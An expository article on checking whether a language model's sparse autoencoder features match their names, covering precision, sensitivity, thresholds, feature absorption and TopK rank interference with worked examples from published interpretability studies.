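# Checking whether a model's feature matches the concept it is named after by observing when it activates

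## What does a feature's name claim about it?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. To understand what happens inside a trained model, interpretability researchers look for directions, or weighted mixes of these numbers, that line up with something a person would recognise. Such a direction is called a feature, and it usually gets a name, such as "Arabic script" or "deception". A feature's value on a token is its activation, and the feature fires when its activation exceeds zero or some stated threshold. Researchers usually test a name first by observing when the feature fires. If the name fits, the feature should fire on text about the concept and not on other text.

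A single neuron, one number in the list, is often a poor candidate for a name, although it would be the simplest choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers mostly use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to recover these combinations.

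### From internal activity to a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Call the activity at one token x. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a learned list of weights, with one weight for each entry of x, and the product w_i · x is large when x points strongly in the same direction as w_i. The learned offset b_i shifts the result up or down, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. If b_i is −1.2, a token with w_i · x = 3.2 gives an activation of 2.0, so the feature fires. A token with w_i · x = 0.7 gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

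The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the activations:

x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Each d_i is a vector of length one, the feature's direction, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activation of the features. This encourages the network to rebuild x from a handful of features and leave the others at zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token.

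Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and together those features accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity.

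The training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and makes no reference to concepts. Training produces numbered units, and any name is added afterward. The feature that Templeton and colleagues named "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, began as number 31,164,353. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, accordingly treat a sparse autoencoder as a set of "linear probes without known labels", where a probe is a simple classifier that reads some property off a model's internal activity. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) similarly calls a feature a candidate unit of analysis that may not correspond to any concept.

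### How a feature gets its name

Researchers name features by starting from either the feature or the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish tasks where the concept is an output that the researcher hopes to discover from tasks where it is an input that the researcher specifies beforehand.

Starting from the feature, someone collects its top-activating examples, the texts on which it fires most strongly, and writes down what they have in common. With millions of features to label, a language model now usually does this. In a basic version that Peng and colleagues describe, the language model sees texts with high activations alongside texts with low ones and has to name the concept the first group shares. The instructions can strongly affect the label. The prompt printed in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the language model excerpts with the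 most relevant tokens marked, along with the words the feature tends to promote in the output, and requires answers in short fragments with "no hedging". If the promoted words cluster tightly around one city, for example, the language model should name the city rather than the broader category. These instructions make the labels readable, but they also make a label based on thin evidence look the same as one based on good evidence.

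Two labels for one feature can also disagree. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the features active on the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". For one feature, the machine label included a restriction to first-person verbs about the passage of time, which the human label left out. For another, the machine label referred to physical action or exertion, which hardly suits the phrase, and the feature's top examples suggested that this label was partly wrong.

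The other method starts with a concept and looks for the feature that best separates texts with it from texts without it. Templeton and colleagues often did this by hand, using a few prompts on the topic and some off it, and kept features that fired on all the on-topic prompts and none of the others. Jørgensen and Hansen automated the search. They ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag by topic (such as "baseball"), through Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a cut-off. They scored every pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1, which combines precision and recall, and kept the 50 best pairs after filtering out rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the model's output. *MAxBench* (2026) similarly scores each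 feature at nine cut-offs and takes its best result.

This kind of search always returns a feature, even if none in the autoencoder corresponds to baseball. One feature will still separate the baseball posts better than the others, and with thousands of candidates, the best score may be partly due to chance. *MAxBench* warns that a feature may not correspond cleanly to the target concept.

Researchers can also build a direction for a chosen concept without an autoencoder. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each emotion. To get the direction for an emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. Each direction was named before they had seen what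 else it responded to, so they then checked it against a separate collection of documents.

### The name as a prediction

However a feature got its name, the name is based on a limited set of texts, and people apply it to all the others. Someone who sees a feature named "harmful requests" will expect it to activate on harmful requests in wording that no one has tested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, asks researchers to treat such descriptions as hypotheses and says they have often been mistaken for conclusions. It judges descriptions by whether they make good predictions about the network.

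Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, wrote the prediction out exactly. They worked with single neurons, but the definition carries over to features. A label E picks out a set of strings, written E, and the claim is that for every input q in a test set,

activation on q > 0 if and only if q belongs to E.

For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the test set might contain the four years, "pizza" and "$5.75". If the feature fails to activate on "2001" or activates on "pizza", that counts against the label. The "if and only if" in the definition matters because it means the label must not describe any text on which the feature is inactive. The definition also shows how vague ordinary labels are. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they note that explanations in plain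 language often need further explanation.

Top-activating examples can't test all of this claim, because they are all cases in which the feature fired. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that such examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do, so a feature whose top examples are all harmful requests may still miss most harmful requests.

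### Counting hits and misses

A fuller test sorts every case by whether the concept is present and whether the feature fires. For example, one could test a hypothetical feature labeled "cooking" on 10,000 texts, 200 of them about cooking.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Concept absent | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

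Four quantities follow from the counts:

- **Precision** is the share of firings in which the concept is present: 160 of 258, or 62 percent.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of cases with the concept in which the feature fires: 160 of 200, or 80 percent. Machine-learning papers often call it recall.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of cases without the concept in which the feature fires anyway: 98 of 9,800, or 1 percent.
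- **Base rate** is how common the concept is in the data: 200 of 10,000, or 2 percent.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that a feature with high precision but low sensitivity, or the reverse, probably represents a narrower or broader category than its label, or a neighbouring one. For example, a "cooking" feature that fires only on cooking texts but misses most of them may be a feature for baking. One that fires on all cooking texts and many others may respond to anything domestic.

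Precision also depends on the data, because the other three quantities determine it:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a cooking feature has a precision of 99 percent on a test set in which half the texts are about cooking, but only 7 percent on one in which one text in a thousand is. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. The false-alarm rate also depends on the test set, because a cooking feature will produce more false alarms on restaurant reviews and farming news than on tax law.

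The counts also depend on three decisions that a percentage alone doesn't show. The first is what to count as a case. Jørgensen and Hansen count whole posts, while Huang and colleagues count a word or phrase and take the highest activation among its tokens. The second is the threshold for firing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts any activation above zero, whereas Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much. The third and hardest is deciding whether the concept is present. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by generating artificial data in which the right answer is known, and Bricken and colleagues could identify Arabic script from the character codes. No such rule exists for sycophancy or deception, so a person or, increasingly, another language model has to decide.

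Papers on this subject use the same terms for different measures. When Bricken and colleagues report high "specificity", they mean that the context is usually present when the feature is on, which is precision. Templeton and colleagues use the word in the same way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines specificity as the share of people without a condition whom a test correctly clears, or one minus the false-alarm rate, and calls precision the positive predictive value. The cooking feature has a specificity of 62 percent in the first sense and 99 percent in the medical sense. Huang and colleagues use "precision" for the share of strings matching the label on which the feature fires, which is sensitivity, and "recall" for precision. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the chance that a feature fires on new texts resembling its activating examples, with no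 label involved, while *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* uses it for whether a feature that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase.

### Three claims under one name

Calling a feature "California" can mean that when it fires, the text is about California. It can also mean that the model is representing California at that moment, whatever the text is about, or that the model is using the idea, so its output would differ without it. Activation checks test the first claim most directly, because they compare when the feature fires with someone's judgement of the text.

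The first two differ in an example from Templeton and colleagues, where a feature's label described the model's intermediate step well but described the text poorly. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature labeled "California" fired, although the sentence never mentions California. A scorer looking for California in the text would count this as a false alarm. But the model has to get from Bryant to the state before it can answer "Sacramento", and switching the feature off had one of the largest effects on that answer.

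The difference between the two claims depends on what counts as representing. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word, and finds three levels. At the loosest level, an internal state represents anything it reliably carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A good activation check establishes representation in this sense. The stricter levels require that the information be useful to the system or in a form it could use, or that the system actually use it. The loosest level also doesn't settle which of several related things a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one can equally be said to represent an edge, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. Similarly, a feature that correlates with several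 related concepts can be said to represent any of them.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's proposal that a state counts as a representation only if it can, in principle, be wrong. Even if that isn't a requirement, the possibility of error matters for scoring. When a "deception" feature activates on an honest message, the label may be bad, or the label may be fine and the model may have misclassified the message as deceptive. The table counts both cases as false positives.

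The third claim needs other evidence. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on typing errors in English prose. They say these tests show only that the feature responds to bugs. To look for an effect on behaviour, they used steering, which means forcing the feature to a high or low value while the model runs. Such a test is needed because, as Bricken and colleagues explain, an autoencoder learns only from the network's activity, so its features could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in what the network does.

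When a feature is named after a mental state or behaviour, it is especially easy to confuse one claim about it with another. The "afraid" direction that Sofroniew and colleagues built responds when a user writes that someone is breaking into their apartment. In their account, directions like this track whichever emotion is relevant at a given token, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how any character feels, including the assistant that the model plays. A high reading therefore shows that fear is relevant at that point, but not whose fear it is.

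## When the feature fires, is the concept there?

The standard way of testing precision began with a feature for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues extracted from their small, one-layer language model. The feature fires on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages in that script. They say they picked it, along with a few others, because it was easy to analyse. A program can recognise Arabic script, so they could check far more tokens than a person has time to read.

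### A formula in place of a judge

Recognising the script takes a little more than looking up characters, because the model's vocabulary often splits one Arabic character into two tokens. The letter ث becomes two separate bytes, for example, and the second byte also occurs in characters from other scripts. Bricken and colleagues therefore gave each token s a score:

score(s) = log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

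The score is a log-likelihood ratio: the log of P(s | Arabic script), the token's probability in Arabic-script text, divided by P(s), its probability in the training data as a whole. A punctuation mark that is equally common in Arabic text and in the full data has a score of zero, and a token that is rarer in Arabic text has a negative score. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, so a token that occurs only in Arabic text is 1/0.0013, or about 770, times as common there as in the data overall. Its score is about 6.6 in natural logarithms, which is the maximum.

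Bricken and colleagues then broke down the feature's activations by this score. Arabic script accounted for 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent where its activation exceeded 5.

A feature with no connection to Arabic would have a share of about 0.13 percent, so the observed share is about 620 times what chance would give (81 / 0.13). Even the weakest activations are about 190 times richer in Arabic than the training data. Rearranging the precision formula gives another way to put it:

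sensitivity / false-alarm rate = (0.81 / 0.19) × (0.9987 / 0.0013) ≈ 3,300

The feature is thus about 3,300 times more likely to fire on a token of Arabic script than on a token of anything else. This rules out coincidence and makes the feature very different from the neuron whose activity matches it most closely, which responds to a mix of non-English languages in which Arabic is a small part.

The 620-fold figure doesn't show what the other 19 percent of firings are. If they were all on Hebrew, the enrichment would be the same. Enrichment is also hard to compare across concepts, because its maximum depends on how rare the concept is. The maximum is 770 here, but it would be 10 for a concept that makes up a tenth of all text. A feature can also be this precise and still miss some Arabic, as this one does.

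*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler check. For one feature, it counts how often each token occurs in each activation range. Most of the tokens are apostrophes, and their share is higher at higher activations. This check needs no probability model, but it works only for features that fire on a small set of tokens.

### When the formula is wrong

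A formula of this kind only approximates the concept, so some of the feature's apparent errors are errors in the formula. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues modelled DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, the feature often fired on text that the formula didn't classify as DNA. In all but two of the disagreements they sampled, the feature did indicate a DNA sequence. The formula had excluded "TGG AGT" because of the space. It had also excluded the opening characters of "5'-TCT", which aren't DNA themselves but indicate that DNA follows.

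The measured precision of the DNA feature was therefore too low. A formula that is too broad makes measured precision too high. The one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, also matches hexadecimal strings, so it would count a firing on one as correct. Either way, someone has to read a sample of the disagreements before treating them as the feature's mistakes.

### Concepts with no character set

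Few concepts allow a formula like this, and Bricken and colleagues give text about fantasy games as an example of one that doesn't. Templeton and colleagues, working with Claude 3 Sonnet, gave the job to another language model, Claude 3 Opus. It saw a feature's description and a passage on which the feature had fired, and graded how well the two matched:

- **0:** the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
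- **1:** the description is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part of it away from the highlighted text.
- **2:** the description is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it.
- **3:** the description cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature.

They collected about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which they named "Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure". They also checked some of the grades by hand.

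Strong activations received consistently high grades for all four features. The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, and they warn that the four aren't representative. They also graded a random selection of features, which were significantly more specific than random neurons from the preceding layer. That comparison is evidence that the autoencoder is useful, but the typical feature could still be much less precise than the bridge feature.

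The rubric also changes what precision means, because it has two middle grades, while the Arabic test sorts tokens into only two groups. Reporting a single percentage requires deciding whether a passage about Alcatraz, graded 1 or 2, counts as a hit for "Golden Gate Bridge".

### Top examples and the rest of the range

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by a researcher who had also worked on sparse autoencoders, draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same graph. It reads the median activation of the bridge feature as having a grade of 0, and estimates by eye that the label fits fewer than 10 percent of the activations. This estimate is compatible with the results that Templeton and colleagues stress, because a feature can fire weakly far more often than it fires strongly.

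Suppose a bridge feature fires on 1,000 passages. On 900 of them it fires weakly, with an average activation of 1, and 180 of those passages are about the bridge. On the other 100 it fires strongly, with an average activation of 8, and 98 of those are about the bridge.

| Way of counting | Precision |
|---|---|
| Strong firings only | 98% |
| Equal numbers of weak and strong firings | 59% |
| All firings, weighted by activation | 57% |
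| All firings, counted equally | 28% |

The top-activating examples all come from the strong group, so someone who reads only those will estimate the precision at about 98 percent, even though 28 percent of all firings are about the bridge. The check is also somewhat circular if the label came from the same examples, since the labeler chose words to fit them.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake, which they thought had affected their own earlier work. Many neurons appear to have a single meaning in their top examples but turn out to have several when you include examples that activate them less. They divided the activation range of each feature and neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. One of them scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0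 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Examples from the higher intervals matched the interpretations better than those from the lower ones.

Equal intervals are a clear improvement on top examples, but they still over-represent strong activations because each interval supplies the same number of examples, even if the lowest contains most of the firings. The second row of the table has this problem. The critique suggests printing each interval's share of all activations beside its examples, which would let readers work out the last row.

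### What a weak activation could mean

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop in precision. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. The feature may respond most to central cases and less to related ones. The autoencoder may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations.

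A feature may also fire without its concept because of interference, which occurs because a model packs many directions into a limited space. Suppose a feature has an offset of −1.2 and its weights overlap by 0.15 with the direction for an unrelated concept. If that concept is present at a strength of 20, it adds 0.15 × 20 = 3.0, and the feature fires at 1.8 even though its own concept is absent. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, the average overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Bricken and colleagues point out that an autoencoder would produce similar errors if it learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one.

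The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the label is too narrow, it should be rewritten, whereas interference is a reason to ignore weak activations. The published examples don't all support the same explanation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. The feature seems to be responding to related ideas, or its label should have been broader. Another feature in the same work responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker activations have nothing to do with spacecraft, and one is on the word "enterprise" in USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with a shuttle. Templeton and colleagues found their transit feature firing weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes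 to use for particular parts. Through-holes can be linked to tunnels, but a reader who looks hard enough will find some link between a concept and almost any passage.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested for such links without using labels, so a poor label couldn't affect the result. The researchers themselves read sets of five short passages, four of which activated the same feature to a similar degree, and picked the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They averaged 65 percent over 56 features from a small model, and 78 percent on the strongest activations. Accuracy was up to 20 percent lower for the weakest activations but remained well above chance. So weak activations aren't just noise, though the passages could share something other than the concept in the label.

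In a second version, all five passages activated the feature, and the odd one out differed only in how strongly. If a feature only marked a concept as present or absent, strength should make no difference and the evaluator should do no better than guess. The evaluator, Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B, picked out a weak example among strong ones 51 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. But the experiment also gives little support to the idea that strength tracks the degree of a concept. If it did, a strong example among weak ones should have been just as easy to find, but the evaluator found it only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

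### Do the weak activations matter?

Both Anthropic studies argue that precision matters most at high activations because those have the largest effect on the model. There is good reason to think so in a one-layer model, where a feature's contribution to the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. An activation of 8 contributes about eight times as much as an activation of 1. Bricken and colleagues therefore weighted the Arabic feature's activations by their size, and most of the total came from Arabic text. They admit that for larger models the argument rests on conjecture and rules of thumb.

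Templeton and colleagues add that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve precision without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. This is evidence that weak activations carry little of the model's internal activity, although that small part could still matter to a particular answer. Weak activations can also add up, as in the invented example, where the 900 weak firings make up more than half of the total activation (900 of 1,700). A commenter replying to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that removing small activations does less damage to a model's predictions, but notes that it does some. The commenter also raises the possibility that the model represents something like deception through the weak activations of several features together, which someone who ignored weak activations would overlook.

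How much this matters depends on how the features are used. When explaining a particular output, it is sensible to start with the strongest features. But if an alarm is meant to go off whenever a feature fires, a false alarm from a weak activation is as bad as one from a strong activation.

### Choosing a threshold

Counting the feature as firing only above a higher threshold can raise precision, but it limits the claim to those stronger activations. When the Arabic feature exceeds 5, the text is in Arabic script 98 percent of the time. For all activations above zero, the figure is still 81 percent. If a report names the feature without giving the threshold, readers may apply the 98 percent figure to every activation.

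A higher threshold also misses true cases. In the invented example, counting only strong firings raises precision from 28 to 98 percent, but it keeps just 98 of the 278 firings that were about the bridge. The critique makes this point about the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the feature were used to detect errors, it would fire on many things that aren't errors, and a threshold high enough to prevent this would miss some errors.

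If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results, the precision figure is much weaker evidence. A high enough threshold leaves only the few strongest examples, and if the label came from such examples, it will fit them. In a fair test, researchers fix the threshold on one set of texts, measure precision on another, and report how many true cases are still above the threshold.

### Measurements across the range

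Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, avoid choosing a threshold by combining all of them. They draw passages from the highest activations and from lower parts of the range, and a language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. They drop the middle group, rank the rest by activation and compute the average precision:

AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

Here p_j and r_j are the precision and sensitivity at threshold j. The measure averages the precision at each passage that has the concept, going down the ranking from the strongest activation. If the first, second and fourth of five passages have it, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92. If the second, third and fourth have it, the average falls to 0.64, because the strongest activation is a false alarm. A false alarm therefore lowers the score more when the activation is stronger.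 Dropping the partly relevant passages probably raises the scores, since many weak activations occur on such passages.

Puri and colleagues applied this to existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, another open model from Meta. Many labels had low average precision even though they scored well on a common test of how accurately a language model can predict activations from the label. When they wrote new labels for the same neurons, average precision rose significantly. The original wording was therefore part of the problem, which supports the suspicion that some units that seem imprecise have the wrong name.

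In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had a language model name 11,082 sparse autoencoder features, also from Llama 3.1 8B, for use in predicting the outcomes of clinical trials. A second language model, given only a feature's name, had to pick out the new passages on which the feature was active. Only 1,772 names (16 percent) reached the required correlation of 0.7 between the second model's choices and the feature's actual activity. The correlation also falls when a feature stays inactive on passages that fit its name, so the other 84 percent didn't necessarily fail because their features activated on passages that didn't fit.

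## When the concept is there, does the feature fire?

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because researchers only have to judge texts on which the feature fired. Sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept whether or not the feature fired on them, so researchers have to find them another way. If a concept occurs in one snippet in 10,000, finding 200 cases takes about two million snippets. The cases also have to be a fair sample. Someone who writes 200 passages about a bridge will probably write typical ones, which a bridge feature is most likely to catch.

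Early evidence covered only a few features. The Arabic-script feature, despite its high precision, did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the". A second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The Golden Gate Bridge feature did better, firing strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. But that sentence is about as clear a case as possible, so it is weak evidence that the feature fires on passing mentions.

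### Searching a large dataset

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers looked for a more representative sample. For each of the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had used to check precision, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. They preferred this to having a model write the texts, because Claude only had to recognise the concept, not reproduce all the ways it comes up in the right proportions. But they found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to use.

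For the other three concepts, they kept snippets rated 9 or 10 and counted a hit if the feature fired on any token in the snippet. Even by this generous standard, the features missed most of the snippets. The tourist-attraction feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about Angkor Wat, and the brain-science feature did not fire anywhere in one about nerve fibres failing to grow through a scar.

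Other features in the same autoencoder fired on more of these snippets, but they didn't always fit the name better. The most sensitive one for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and the most sensitive one for transit had no clear meaning. High sensitivity is easy to get without precision, since a feature that fires on everything has a sensitivity of 100 percent. But for tourist attractions, a feature for the history of such places fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, so it may have fit the name better.

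Some of the misses may occur because a feature's label is too broad. The top examples for the brain-science feature are mostly people recommending books on neuroscience or asking whether to study it, while the nerve-fibre passage it missed is technical. The feature may respond to neuroscience as a topic of conversation, which is narrower than the label "brain sciences". The search can't distinguish a feature with too broad a label from one that fails unpredictably, because the label determined which snippets counted as examples of the concept.

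### Testing without a label

Tian and colleagues tested features without using their labels. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets on which it fires, each with the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Ten snippets came from the feature's strongest activations in a sample of two million tokens, and five from a random draw weighted by activation. They showed the snippets to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and asked for new texts that kept what the snippets had in common and varied only in the ways the snippets did. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which it fires. In early trials, adding a machine-written label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

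Their main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the activity of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They kept a feature only if at least 15 snippets in the two million tokens activated it and at least 90 percent of its snippets still activated it after being shortened. Without the second condition, a feature that needs a paragraph of context would seem insensitive because the snippets were short. The results therefore describe fairly common features that can activate with little context.

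Most of these features had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with a standard interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to predict where the feature fires. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. So about one in sixteen of these well-labeled features missed at least half of the new texts resembling its own examples. Eight of the features fired on none of the new texts. Tian and colleagues suspect that three of the eight didn't fire because the new texts began with the target words and so gave the feature no context.

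These figures are meaningful only if the new texts resemble the feature's original snippets. To check, annotators compared a feature's snippets with one further text, without knowing where it came from. They judged 79 percent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be "indistinguishable" from the snippets, compared with 83 percent of 24 real activating texts. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. This is good evidence that most of the misses were failures of the feature, though with samples this small the true gap could be closer to 20 points than to four.

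Average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features. It was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend across seven autoencoder designs, including one designed to fix other problems with large autoencoders. The actual decline could be steeper, because the shortened-snippet condition excluded 51 percent of features at the smaller size and 79 percent at the larger.

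### Splitting and absorption

One possible reason for the decline is that a wide autoencoder can learn narrower features, which can fire in place of a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letters of words, which leave little room for dispute. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for words starting with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm once noticed, because you can predict which feature will fire from a simple rule.

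To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that as a split. Adding the second feature clearly raised F1 for L but hardly changed it for N.

Other gaps don't follow such a simple rule. One feature looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they show that the sparsity penalty encourages it whenever one concept always comes with another. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that doesn't fire when an "algebra" feature does.

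Let m be the model's direction for mathematics and a its direction for algebra. They have length one and are at right angles, so m · m = 1, a · a = 1 and m · a = 0. A geometry passage produces the activity x = m. An algebra passage produces x = m + a, because algebra is also mathematics.

Suppose the autoencoder first learns the features a person would want. The math feature computes m · x and contributes m to the reconstruction, while the algebra feature computes a · x and contributes a. Both activations are 1 on the algebra passage, so the reconstruction, m + a, is perfect, and the sparsity penalty applies to a total activation of 2.

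Now make two changes. The math feature computes (m − a) · x, and the algebra feature contributes m + a.

| Passage | Math feature | Algebra feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, x = m | (m − a) · m = 1 | a · m = 0 | m |
| Algebra, x = m + a | (m − a) · (m + a) = 1 − 1 = 0 | a · (m + a) = 1 | m + a |

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total activation on the algebra passage has fallen from 2 to 1. Training favours this solution because it has the lower penalty, even though the math feature no longer fires on algebra. If the algebra feature's direction must have length one, its activation is √2 (about 1.41), which is still below 2.

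If 10 percent of passages are about mathematics, including the 3 percent that are about algebra, the math feature now has a sensitivity of 70 percent. Its precision is still 100 percent, so a precision check can't detect the problem. Reading the top examples won't reveal it either, unless someone notices that algebra is missing.

This derivation assumes that the directions are at right angles and that each concept always has the same strength. In a simulation, Chanin and colleagues let the general concept's strength vary. The general concept's feature then sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific one, for example at 0.22 instead of 1. Raising the threshold to improve precision would turn these weak but correct firings into misses.

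Chanin and colleagues also confirmed that the "short" feature in Gemma carries the missing information. Its direction includes a small component for "starts with S". Setting this feature to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did, and the effect disappeared once they had removed the S component. The information was therefore still in the autoencoder, but in a different feature from the one that seemed to represent it.

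They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where one other feature clearly takes over and the main feature doesn't activate at all. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a related score from SAEBench, a standard set of autoencoder tests. If the main feature misses three of ten cases and other features cover all three, absorption is 30 percent. First letters are convenient for measuring absorption because there is a right answer for every word. The results don't show how much absorption contributes to the gaps in a feature such as "brain sciences".

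### When other features take the available places

TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations, so a feature can have a positive score and still not fire because k others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that a larger k makes the problem worse for rare features, even though it lets more features be active. The experiment used GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model, with three autoencoder widths and three values of k. It measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase.

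| Places available (k) | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a very close cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Changing the width changed the result by less than two percentage points. k seems to matter because a larger k includes features with lower scores, which are so close together that a small change in wording can reorder them. The last column gives the share of texts on which the lowest-scoring feature included was less than 0.01 above the highest-scoring feature left out. For example, with 128 features included, one rare feature ranked 128th on a sentence about the band BIGBANG and 155th on a paraphrase of it.

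Weak activations are also less reliable under paraphrasing. Across all active features, those closest to the cutoff stopped firing on 94.1 percent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest above it. In an autoencoder that learns a separate threshold for each feature, the corresponding rates were 62 and 1.5 percent.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem during training. They added a penalty for features that are active on the original text but, on the paraphrase, don't stay far enough above the features just below the cutoff. On texts not used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely affected reconstruction. The gain was much smaller in Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and there was none in Gemma.

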